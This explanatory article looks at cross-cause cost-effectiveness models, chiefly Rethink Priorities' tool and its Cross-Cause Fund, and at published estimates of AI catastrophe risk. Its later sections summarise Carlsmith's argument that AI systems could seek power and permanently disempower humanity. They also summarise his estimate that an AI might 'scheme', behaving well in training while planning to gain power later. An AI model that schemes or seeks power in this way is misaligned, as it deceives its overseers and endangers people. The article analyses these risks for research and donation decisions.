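# Cross-cause cost-effectiveness models that use estimates of AI catastrophe risk

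## What cross-cause cost-effectiveness models do

A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (or cross-cause model) estimates, in a single unit, how much good a dollar does in different causes, so that donors can compare them. The causes are usually global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. These catastrophes include AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Most people who build these models belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how money and time can do the most good. The best-known models come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in that movement.

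A donor may ask whether $10,000 does more good if it pays for AI safety work, for nets that protect children from malaria, or for campaigns to get hens out of cages. *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared the nets with the hen campaigns. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that nets save a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cost of one cent each.

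A donor who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's will find the campaigns 10,000 times better than nets. If the donor values the hen's year at a hundredth of the human's, the campaigns are still 100 times better. A donor who thinks that hens do not suffer in any way that matters should give the campaigns nothing. The prices are ten years old, but the ranking still depends on how much a hen's year is worth. Karnofsky gave no such price for AI safety and thought that comparisons involving catastrophic risk were much harder to quantify.

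### The arithmetic

Cross-cause models use a few standard tools.

- Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives.
- A DALY (disability-adjusted life year) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. When Rethink Priorities researchers speak of "1 DALY for $1000", they mean that every $1,000 averts one such loss.
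- Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average dollar so far. If $10 million does 100 units of good and $100 million does 200, the extra $90 million has bought no more than the first $10 million did.
- Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. A modeller who thinks a risk lies between 1% and 20% has the computer pick a value in that range, do the sum and repeat it 100,000 times, which gives an average and a spread.

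A few extreme results may account for most of a simulation's average, so the average can be far from the result of a typical run. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes running thousands to millions of simulations for each fund being compared. To limit the effect of extreme results, it includes an option to discount those above the 97.5th percentile.

For work on AI risk the basic formula is:

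benefit per dollar = p × f × V / C

Here p is the probability of AI catastrophe over a stated period (the risk input), f is the fraction of p that the work removes (its tractability), V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C is the cost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 5% and that $10 million removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk, lowering it from 5% to 4.99995%. If V counts only the 8 billion people alive today, with 30 years left each, it equals 240 billion life-years. The expected benefit is then 0.05 × 0.00001 × 240 billion, or 120,000 life-years, at about $83 each. That is close to GiveWell's old estimate of the cost per life-year for malaria nets.

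The closeness means little, because a tenfold error in any input changes the answer tenfold. A life-year costs about $830 if p is 0.5% instead of 5%, and about $8,300 if p stays at 5% but f is one ten-millionth. Counting future generations in V lowers the cost, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

The formula is also a simplification. A grant can backfire, which makes f negative. V also depends on other dangers. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that preventing an AI catastrophe is worth much less if a nuclear war follows soon after.

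Researchers can measure the direct effect of a health programme in a trial. They can give nets to some villages and not to others, count the deaths in both, and divide the cost by the difference. No such trial is possible for human extinction, so p and f have to come from argument and expert opinion. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2024), by Rethink Priorities staff, says that "we're largely guessing" about most of the key empirical claims on catastrophic risk and animal welfare, such as the claim that a given AI governance project has more than a 0.003% chance of success. It adds that the same is probably true of many health projects once a modeller includes indirect effects, such as what the survivors go on to eat.

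### From a spreadsheet to a fund

In 2016, Michael Dickens built an early cross-cause model, a spreadsheet, to decide where to donate. Its main contribution was a way to handle unreliable estimates. Dickens began with a prior, a distribution for how good charitable projects of a given type tend to be, and treated each cost-effectiveness estimate as a noisy measurement. A noisier measurement leaves the final figure closer to the prior.

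The effect can be strong. In an invented example, the prior is centred on 1, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. One project has an estimate of 1,000, with an error of half an order of magnitude. The prior and the estimate get equal weight on the logarithmic scale, so the adjusted median is about 32. A second project has an estimate of 1,000,000, with an error of one and a half orders of magnitude. That estimate gets a tenth of the weight, so the adjusted median is about 4, and the second project ranks below the first despite its much larger raw estimate.

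In Dickens's spreadsheet, the raw estimate for AI safety was about 100 times that for animal advocacy. After the adjustment, AI safety came out at about 10,000 times the direct effect of cash transfers to poor households, and animal advocacy at about 20,000 times. When Dickens then gave every kind of project the same, lower prior, the two figures fell to 119 and 240. Animal advocacy still ranked higher, but both figures had shrunk more than eightyfold. Peter Wildeford's *A Case for Empirical Cause Prioritization* (2016) quoted a larger change from Dickens's calculations, in which AI safety was 10^51 times as important as work on global poverty when the estimate was taken literally, and 15,000 times after the adjustment. With a correction that large, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

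Between January and May 2017, the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group of student volunteers, used models in deciding where to donate £10,000. The organisers thought that effective altruists collected too many considerations and too seldom weighed them against one another, and that having to donate real money by a deadline would force people to weigh them. The group built four quantitative models, one for each shortlisted organisation, and gave the money to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

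Jacob L and Sittler report in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that four of the project's nine members dropped out. The two organisers drew up the shortlist themselves, partly on hunches about impact and partly on which organisations would be interesting to model. They considered the models, produced in the project's last few weeks, its main intellectual contribution, but also called them extremely speculative. A model can compare only the options someone chooses to include, so this informal selection limited what the Oxford models could compare.

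In 2023, Rethink Priorities published a series of reports called CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"). It questioned the common beliefs that donors should simply maximise expected value and that doing so makes reducing extinction risk the top priority. It considered several kinds of risk aversion. It also tested how the value of preventing extinction changes with assumptions about the future, and found that the value was astronomical under only a few of them.

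CURVE ended with a public tool, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM). Users enter ranges for the inputs and get ranges of results. When the tool launched, Rethink Priorities (2023) warned that the tool's limitations made it inadequate for definitive comparisons.

The CCM can rank projects, but it does not show how to split a budget among them. In July 2024, Rethink Priorities released two tools for this in its CRAFT series ("Charitable Resource Allocation Frameworks and Tools"). The Portfolio Builder divides a sum of money according to the donor's attitude to risk and how quickly each cause runs out of good opportunities. The Moral Parliament Tool divides money among projects through a simulated vote or bargain between moral views.

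The newest model guides actual donations. On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities announced the Cross-Cause Fund, which splits donors' pooled money among eight existing funds: two in global health, three in animal welfare, and one each for nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. The model behind it combines many of the earlier pieces. It scores every fund under each of several worldviews (bundles of moral and empirical assumptions). It then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time that fund receives money to reflect diminishing returns. A companion quiz, Donor Compass, lets people run the model on their own assumptions. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Nenadov Webster reported a first payout of more than $700,000.

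In this model, the chance of AI catastrophe also lowers the scores of other causes. In the version Rethink Priorities described at the launch, if a worldview includes an X% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model takes X% off the score of every fund that does not work on AI risk, since a catastrophe could cut short the good those funds do. A change in this probability affects the comparison almost entirely through the value of AI safety work. If the probability goes from 2% to 20%, the basic formula makes AI safety work ten times as valuable, while a malaria grant keeps 80% of its value instead of 98%.

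The model does not yet use simulation throughout. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that most inputs are still single numbers and that full distributions are planned. The fund's home page also expresses lower confidence in the split among the catastrophic risk funds, because it depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each of AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons.

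Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing causes. Its chief executive has said that a rival model from another group would be welcome because people could then compare specific choices.

### The case for writing the numbers down

Anyone who splits a budget between hen welfare and AI safety is implicitly making assumptions about how much hens matter and how likely an AI catastrophe is. Rethink Priorities argues that nobody can keep all of these assumptions in mind and apply them consistently to every option, and that a model at least lets others see and criticize them. Using numbers also makes estimates more precise. "A small chance of success" might mean 1% or 0.001%, and a project is a thousand times less valuable if its chance is the second.

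Dickens's spreadsheet shows how well this process can work. A commenter went through the inputs line by line and objected, among other things, to the assumption that people in the far future would be one-fifth as likely to create the worst possible world as the best. Dickens agreed that this was too high and lowered the figure to one-fiftieth. Dickens also found an arithmetic error that had inflated one estimate by several orders of magnitude and put the wrong project at the top. Both corrections were possible because the calculations were public, and they show how easily a large error can get into this kind of model.

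It is less clear whether explicit models reduce bias. Rethink Priorities holds that a model is harder to fudge than informal reasoning, because the modeller has to accept the result once the numbers and formulas are set, but somebody still has to set them. After the launch of the Cross-Cause Fund, a commenter complained that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and that this mattered in a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. The chief executive disputed this description of the team and asked critics to name an input they thought wrong. That is a fair request, and publication lets critics meet it. It works less well for an input such as f, where critics have no better evidence than the modellers.

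### Dividing the budget by judgement

The main alternative is to set a budget for each cause without a formula, then look for the best grants within each budget. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has done this for a decade and calls it worldview diversification. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews among which the organization divides its money: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. It doesn't claim to offer a precise formula for balancing them.

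The argument rests partly on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve about twice as much. Suppose a budget is divided into ten equal shares among ten worldviews, and one share does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting all ten shares in the best worldview would achieve 2 × 5 = 10 units, while putting one share in each would achieve 5 + 9 = 14. With these returns, spreading the money does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one worldview is ahead by orders of magnitude, and some of the models above put AI safety that far ahead of global poverty.

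Coefficient Giving now relies more on the philosophical claim that some worldviews have no common scale. On this view, someone who values bonds within a present-day society and someone who adds up welfare over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, and no conversion between their units can settle that. If the claim is right, using a single unit in a cross-cause model already means adopting one worldview's scale. Coefficient Giving calls the claim controversial and accepts that its approach will not maximise impact by any single standard.

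Critics who like the general idea still object to how the grantmaker has applied it. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* argues that the worldviews Open Philanthropy used at the time did not justify large grants to ordinary global health charities when the money could instead go to animal welfare or the long-term future. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* makes the more technical argument that separate budgets imply inconsistent relative values, so a funder using them could do better without giving anything up.

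For example, the last dollar spent on health might buy 1 unit of health in each of two years, while the last dollar spent on animal welfare buys 10 units of animal welfare in the first year and 30 in the second. Moving a dollar from animals to health in the first year and a dollar back in the second leaves total health unchanged and adds 20 units of animal welfare. Someone who cares only about people and someone who cares only about animals could both accept that trade, but a funder that keeps its budgets fixed would not make it.

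## How Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model works

The CCM is a web tool that estimates how many DALYs each $1,000 spent on a charitable project would avert. A user picks the project and adjusts the assumptions about it. Eight people designed and wrote the tool, including Michael Dickens, who had built the 2016 spreadsheet. It came out in late 2023 with an introduction by Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities.

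Most inputs are ranges whose bounds and shape the user can change, and each Monte Carlo simulation makes 150,000 draws from every range. The CCM also simulates chance events. If a project would avert 100 DALYs when it works but has a 30% chance of failing, the CCM records zero in about 30% of the runs and 100 in the rest. Recording 70 in every run would give the same average, but Rethink Priorities wanted users to see how often their money would achieve nothing.

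The tool uses a different method for each of the three causes. For health projects, it takes existing estimates from GiveWell and others and puts a range around them. For farmed animals, it calculates the benefit from the population size, the share the project reaches, the improvement in the animals' lives and the cost. It then scales the result down by the probability that the animals are sentient and by their capacity for welfare, using defaults from Rethink Priorities' research on moral weights. For extinction risk, it simulates the future of humanity and counts the years of human life that the project adds or removes.

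A separate part of the tool estimates the value of research into better health and animal projects. It combines the chance that a study finds an improvement with how much money would move as a result. It also counts against the research what its budget could have achieved if donors had spent it directly on projects.

### The inputs for an extinction-risk project

The default projects address AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), AI misuse, nuclear weapons, pandemics, nanotechnology and natural disasters. Some are small and some are "megaprojects" that cost billions. After choosing one, the user sets the following inputs. The figures are defaults for AI projects, as users reported them after the tool's launch.

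1. The cost. The AI Misalignment Megaproject costs between $8 billion and $20 billion.
2. The chance that the project has no effect on the risk. For the megaproject this is 97.3%.
3. The chance that an effect, if there is one, is good. This is 70% for the megaproject, which leaves a 30% chance that the effect is to raise the risk.
4. The size of the effect. A successful Small-scale AI Misalignment Project lowers the risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055, or 1 to 55 in a million. If the megaproject backfires, it raises the risk by 30% of the amount by which a success would have lowered it.
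5. The duration of the effect. The model assumes that a project can change the risk for a few decades but not permanently.
6. Later extinction risk. The user divides the future into "risk eras" and gives each one a fixed yearly probability of extinction.
7. The cut-off date, after which benefits no longer count. The default is the year 3023, and until then the Earth's capacity limits the population.

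Many cost-effectiveness estimates leave out the possibility that a project will backfire. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a talk on the research behind the tool, Clatterbuck explained that a project with a low chance of success and a fair chance of doing harm can still be worth funding if it would remove a great deal of risk. For projects with smaller effects, which Clatterbuck considered more realistic, the probability and size of the harm become extremely important.

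If the user moves the cut-off far beyond 3023, the model adds inputs for the speed at which people spread through space, the density of stars they can settle and the population around each star. It assumes that people spread at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. An expansion that lasts ten times as long therefore reaches a thousand times as many stars.

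The model also counts disasters that kill many people without causing extinction. With the default settings, much of the value of work on pandemics and natural disasters over the next thousand years comes from preventing these smaller events.

### Where the probability of AI catastrophe enters

The CCM's nearest equivalent to p in the basic formula is the yearly risk of extinction while the project has an effect. A user who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction from AI over 50 years would need to convert it to about 0.1% a year. The defaults assume that the yearly risk is fairly low even if the risk per century is high.

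How much this number matters depends on how the tool measures a project's effect, and the descriptions of this are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, Rethink Priorities described the effect as a proportional reduction in yearly risk. The tool's own text, as quoted by a commenter, described a success that "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.001 and 0.05". (Existential risk is the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.) If a success removes a hundredth of the risk, it removes twice as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 5%. But if a success removes one percentage point, doubling p without changing the effect size doesn't increase the benefit at this step.

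A higher yearly risk in later eras has the opposite effect and makes preventing extinction today less valuable. In a hypothetical example, if a project prevents extinction today and the yearly risk after that is 0.1%, humanity survives for an average of about 630 of the next 1,000 years. If the later risk is 1% a year, the average is about 100 years, so preventing extinction today is worth less than a sixth as much. Somebody who thinks AI will remain dangerous for centuries should therefore raise both the near-term and the later figures, and the second change offsets some or all of the first.

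In its introduction to the model, Rethink Priorities gave no default probability of AI catastrophe and cited no survey or forecast to support one. The model's defaults do not come from a long-form report. When a commenter asked for documents explaining them, Shiller replied that they were the team's best guesses and that the process behind them "wasn't always principled or systematic". The team had meant to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on the values.

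The CCM also covers less than AI catastrophe as defined here. It includes extinction and smaller disasters, but not outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control to AI. In the comments on the launch post, Ryan Greenblatt said he thought that most existential risk was of this kind and that the main question was who ends up controlling the world's resources. If he is right, a user who enters only the probability of extinction leaves out most of the risk.

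### One AI project from start to finish

For example, in 150,000 runs of the AI Misalignment Megaproject, the project has no effect on the risk in about 145,950, lowers it in about 2,835 and raises it in about 1,215. Even when the project lowers the risk, it usually doesn't change the outcome, because humanity would have survived anyway or dies out despite the project.

The next step requires knowing how much a successful project lowers the probability of extinction. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch post, Nuño Sempere used the default inputs to estimate that the megaproject would lower existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed out that this calculation left out backfires. Dividing 0.6% by the 2.7% chance of any effect gives about 22%, so this example assumes that a success lowers the probability of extinction by 20 percentage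 points and a backfire raises it by 6 points. The project then prevents extinction in 567 runs and causes it in about 73, for a net 494 extinctions prevented in 150,000 runs, or 0.33%.

Suppose also that preventing extinction preserves a population of 8 billion for the next 1,000 years, or 8 trillion life-years. The expected benefit is 0.33% of that, about 26 billion life-years. At a cost of $14 billion, the middle of the default range, the project yields about 1,900 life-years per $1,000.

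The tool's average was 1,611. The effect size and the population in this example are assumptions, so the close match is partly luck. If Sempere's 0.6% already included the 70% chance that an effect is good, the answer would be about 3,000. But the example shows that the inputs can give a result in the low thousands without any space settlement or digital minds. That result depends on a 1,000-year future and a 1.9% chance that $14 billion greatly reduces the risk.

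The project has no effect in 97.3% of runs, so the median result is zero. It can do good in at most 1.9% of runs and harm in at most 0.8%, so the middle 95% of results are also all zero. In the example, the whole average of 1,611 life-years per $1,000 comes from about 0.4% of runs, each of which produces roughly 570,000 life-years per $1,000. No run produces a result close to the average, so a donor who reads only that figure might wrongly imagine a project that reliably does about that much good.

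### The published results

In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo posted the average results for the default projects. The extinction-risk figures varied between simulations, and Grilo thought they were accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Default project | Average DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Small-scale AI Misuse Project | 269,000 |
| Small-scale Nuclear Safety Project | 48,000 |
| Small-scale Biorisk Project | 8,915 |
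| Small-scale AI Misalignment Project | 1,718 |
| AI Misalignment Megaproject | 1,611 |
| Cage-free Chicken Campaign | 714 |
| Shrimp Ammonia Intervention | 397 |
| Generic Carp Intervention | 37 |
| Shrimp Slaughter Intervention | 10 |
| Good health and development project | 39 |
| GiveWell's bar for funding | 21 |
| Direct cash transfers | 2 |

The AI misalignment megaproject comes out about 77 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's bar, but only 2.3 times as cost-effective as the cage-free campaign for hens. Cutting its chance of success by 56% would make it only as cost-effective as that campaign. The small AI misuse project comes out about 380 times as cost-effective as the cage-free campaign and more than 150 times as cost-effective as the small misalignment project. Both are small projects on AI risk, so the gap between them must come largely from guesses about the individual projects.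 That gap is far larger than the one between misalignment work and the cage-free campaign, so AI safety as a whole has no single place in this ranking.

Health results are much less spread out. For cash transfers, the tool reported an average of 2 DALYs per $1,000, a median of about 1.5, and a 90% range equivalent to roughly 1.1 to 2.5. The narrow range is weak evidence that the central estimate is right. Grilo noticed that Rethink Priorities had elsewhere derived a figure of 1.2 from GiveWell's estimates, well below the tool's average. Shiller replied that the health figures were probably accurate only to about an order of magnitude and might be out of date.

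The page first listed the median cost for cash transfers as $1.54 per DALY, next to an average of about $610. Shiller thought that the tool had printed DALYs per $1,000 under the wrong label. The team planned to stop reporting dollars per DALY, partly because the cost per DALY is infinite in every run where a project achieves nothing. The tool also labeled durations in years as hours for the shrimp slaughter project, making them nearly 9,000 times too short. Michael Johnston found this bug, and Shiller fixed it.

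Rethink Priorities drew more cautious conclusions than the table suggests. With inputs the team found plausible, projects to reduce extinction risk had by far the highest expected value over the long term, but no simulation of ordinary size could estimate that value reliably. The best animal projects had a much higher expected value than the best health projects, with somewhat more uncertainty.

### Why 150,000 runs are too few

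When the user allows a long future, the average for an extinction-risk project can be hugely positive in one simulation and hugely negative in the next. It stabilizes only after billions of runs. Dan Keys suggested that this happens because so few runs include a success. If a project has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, a simulation of 150,000 runs will typically contain only one or two successes, and about 22% of such simulations will contain none. The estimated value of survival then rests on one or two draws from a range that may span many orders of magnitude.

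Space settlement makes this worse. Shiller explained that a 1% difference in the rate of cubic growth can lead to huge differences in population over 50,000 years. The most extreme run then determines whether the average is positive or negative. If a quarter of a project's effects are backfires, the average will be negative in about a quarter of simulations, even if the true expected value is large and positive.

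This problem comes from the method of calculation, and there are ways around it. Keys proposed running all 150,000 simulations on the value of survival alone, then combining the result with the probability that the project makes the difference, which a modeller can calculate directly from the inputs. Dickens had also wanted to use direct calculation while working on the CCM, but the team lacked the time to build it. Dickens wrote the code after the launch, unpaid, but had not tried running the CCM on it. Soon after the launch, the team said it would let users run billions of samples.

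None of this helps users choose inputs. Rethink Priorities found that rare combinations of extreme values produced much of the expected value even for fairly ordinary projects. Some of these results were too extreme to fit on the tool's charts. The upper bound of an input's range can therefore matter more than its middle, and people usually have less evidence for the upper bound.

### Caveats and objections

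The CCM draws each input independently, which Rethink Priorities warned could reverse a conclusion. If projects are most likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, the harm falls on the largest populations, and the expected value of extinction-risk work might be massively negative. The team had no particular reason to expect such a link, and said the model might be the best available until somebody proposes one. However, a user cannot detect the effect of such a link by changing the range of one input at a time.

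Edo Arad pointed out that the CCM simulates each project separately, so it can assume different answers to an uncertain question that affects both projects, such as whether shrimp are sentient. That makes it harder to tell how often one project beats the other. Agustín Covarrubias, a co-developer, replied that the tool had once stored draws to deal with this and that the aim was to keep variation between simulations small. Small variation makes the averages comparable, but a donor still cannot tell how often shrimp work beats hen work when the same facts hold for both.

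Many commenters disputed the model's defaults. Sempere thought that $8 billion should buy much more than a 3% chance of affecting AI risk. Shiller was sceptical that money could achieve so much, arguing that if alignment is very hard, no amount of money may solve it, and if it is easy, developers will solve it without the donor's help. Even if the difficulty lies between those extremes, somebody has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. Shiller accepted that the chance of having some effect might be higher, because "a few billion dollars is likely to shake things up", but that the chance of the effect being good might then be lower. Together, these two changes could raise or lower the value of the megaproject, so the exchange left that value unsettled.

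Michael St. Jules thought the 1,000-year cut-off was far too short for people who care about the distant future, and several times too long for a case based on people alive now and their near descendants. Covarrubias called it a compromise within a divided team. Zach Stein-Perlman objected that even with a later cut-off, the model underestimated what advanced technology could do with the resources of space, perhaps by a factor of more than 10^20. Shiller agreed that the model underestimates the expected value of the far future, but pointed out that users can enter expansion near the speed of light and a quintillion minds per star. With such inputs, the tool will favour extinction-risk work whatever the other settings, and the donor's choice then depends on their attitude to risk.

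A longer cut-off also makes the comparison more lopsided, because extinction-risk projects get credit for centuries of later life, while health and animal projects get credit only for their direct effects. The model ignores, for instance, any effect of saving a child on economic growth a century later. Shiller defended leaving out such side effects, arguing that they are so uncertain that the choice of which ones to include could determine the answer. That is a good reason to omit them from a first version. But because the table counts a thousand years of consequences for AI work and only the immediate consequences for malaria nets, a large gap between the two is partly a product of the design.

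The model does not represent AI projects that improve the long-run future without making extinction less likely, and it cannot represent a pause in AI development that lowers the risk now but raises it later. To model a project to build a safe superintelligence that would then protect humanity, Shiller suggested setting the later risk very low and treating the donor's money as slightly raising the chance of reaching that low-risk future.

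Caleb P, another commenter, predicted that users would rely on the defaults despite any warnings. Shiller called the criticism fair and suggested offering several sets of defaults, each based on a different group's views. That would have helped especially with AI risk, since a single default leaves out most of the disagreement. The published averages are best read as examples of how the calculation works.

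### Its status in late 2026

In 2023, Rethink Priorities planned to keep developing the CCM and to use it to choose its own research projects. The team fixed bugs after the launch, and Clatterbuck was still recommending the tool to donors in early 2024. Rethink Priorities has since moved its development work to the newer model behind the Cross-Cause Fund. When it announced the fund in May 2026, it named CURVE, the research series that produced the CCM, as one of the foundations of the newer model. It did not say whether it had retired the CCM.

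The CCM uses a single cut-off date, while the newer model divides the future into six periods, the last of which begins after 500 years. The weight on each period depends on the worldview, and these weights matter as much as the cut-off does in the CCM. Rethink Priorities staff confirmed to a commenter that any weight meaningfully above zero on the last period gives funds working on catastrophic risk a very large score. The fund limits this effect by combining 14 worldviews, some of which give that period no weight.

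The newer model also gives users less room to make the changes described above. Rethink Priorities estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness in advance and uses it as a fixed input under every worldview. The CCM lets users change the success rate, the chance of backfiring and the yearly risk of extinction, so it is useful for testing assumptions about AI risk even though its defaults are three years old.

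## The probability of AI catastrophe

Rethink Priorities cited no survey or forecast for the risk figures in the CCM, so users have to find their own sources. Published estimates of AI catastrophe range from less than one in a million to more than 75%. They differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because people are answering different questions.

### What a risk figure has to specify

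A modeller can use a probability of AI catastrophe only if it comes with a defined outcome, a time period and an assumption about how much safety work others will do anyway.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. Its probability depends heavily on which meaning is used. For example, Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that if AI takes over, the chance of human extinction in the next 300 years is about 25%. On that view, a 10% chance of takeover implies about a 2.5% chance of extinction from takeover. A model can use either probability, as long as V is the value of avoiding the same outcome.

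The period an estimate covers matters because the same beliefs imply a higher probability of catastrophe over a longer period. Some estimates end in 2070 and many in 2100, while the most quoted survey question has no end date.

The assumption about safety work is the easiest to miss. In the basic formula, p should be the risk that remains if the donor gives nothing and everyone else acts as they otherwise would. If p is instead the risk in a world where nobody responds to the danger, the donation's estimated benefit includes removing risk that companies, governments and other donors would have removed anyway.

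*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Its probabilities assume business as usual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an older survey question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered the original. The paper lists the added word as one possible reason for the higher median, along with the self-selected audience and more than two years of AI progress.

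### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed public estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

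1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%). This was Carlsmith's own forecast, drawing on research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion. He told readers who disagreed to put in their own number.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Many useful tasks seem to need planning and strategic awareness. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems can do the work without either.
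3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Developers select systems for their measured behaviour and don't directly control their objectives. On the other hand, ordinary testing may expose many problems, and training hard against visible power-seeking may go a long way.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). The less responsible developers will probably take the risk and put pressure on the rest. But smaller accidents should come first as warnings, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.
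5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%). A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing control of the world. Carlsmith thought that a society that had let things get that far would nonetheless be in serious trouble.
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Carlsmith had not thought much about this one.

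Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. Using low and high values for the inputs gave him results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. Expecting APS systems sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because setting the first premise to 100% and keeping the others unchanged gives only 7.9%. He must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise, unless he was adding more for scenarios the argument doesn't cover.

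Of the premises in Carlsmith's argument, the first has the most clearly outdated estimate, and its probability should now be well above 65%. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on extinction risks, estimated when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2033.

The estimate covers catastrophes caused by misaligned AI that seeks power, but not those in which people use AI to seize control or cause a disaster. It assumes ordinary efforts to prevent and correct failures, so it is closer than a business-as-usual figure to the p that a model needs.

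### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the report and give their own probabilities. The highest overall estimate, above 77%, came from Nate Soares, who wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 5% was much too low. The lowest, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad. The median of the twelve estimates is about 3% and the mean about 17%.

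Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about the same premises. Their combined answers, from May 2023, appear below with those of three reviewers.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
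| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

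Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on three premises and gave lower probabilities for the other three, each by a factor of at most 2.6. His overall estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected people to be able to correct misaligned systems, and thought the values of any systems they failed to correct would probably be only slightly wrong.

Most of the disagreement is about what happens once powerful systems exist. Thorstad and the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible by 2070. But Thorstad doubted that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to seek power, and that disempowerment, if it happened, would be permanent. The superforecasters gave the fifth premise an eighth of Carlsmith's probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, at the other extreme, thought that useful warnings might never come and that society would respond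 badly if they did.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters directly about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence). They estimated a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. Together these estimates imply at least a 2.4% chance by 2200, more than twice their 1% estimate for 2070.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. He did not find their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how much weight their record on short-term questions should carry for forecasts decades ahead, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Their forecasts also predate three years of rapid progress in AI.

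### Why 25% for scheming is not a risk input

Carlsmith later published another number that a modeller could easily mistake for p. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a probability of about 25% for "scheming", in which an AI performs well in training largely as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

The 25% estimate applies if somebody has used "baseline" methods to train a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Baseline methods means training on large amounts of data and then on human feedback, using varied real-world tasks that take a long time. Carlsmith thought fairly simple changes, such as shorter tasks, might lower the figure.

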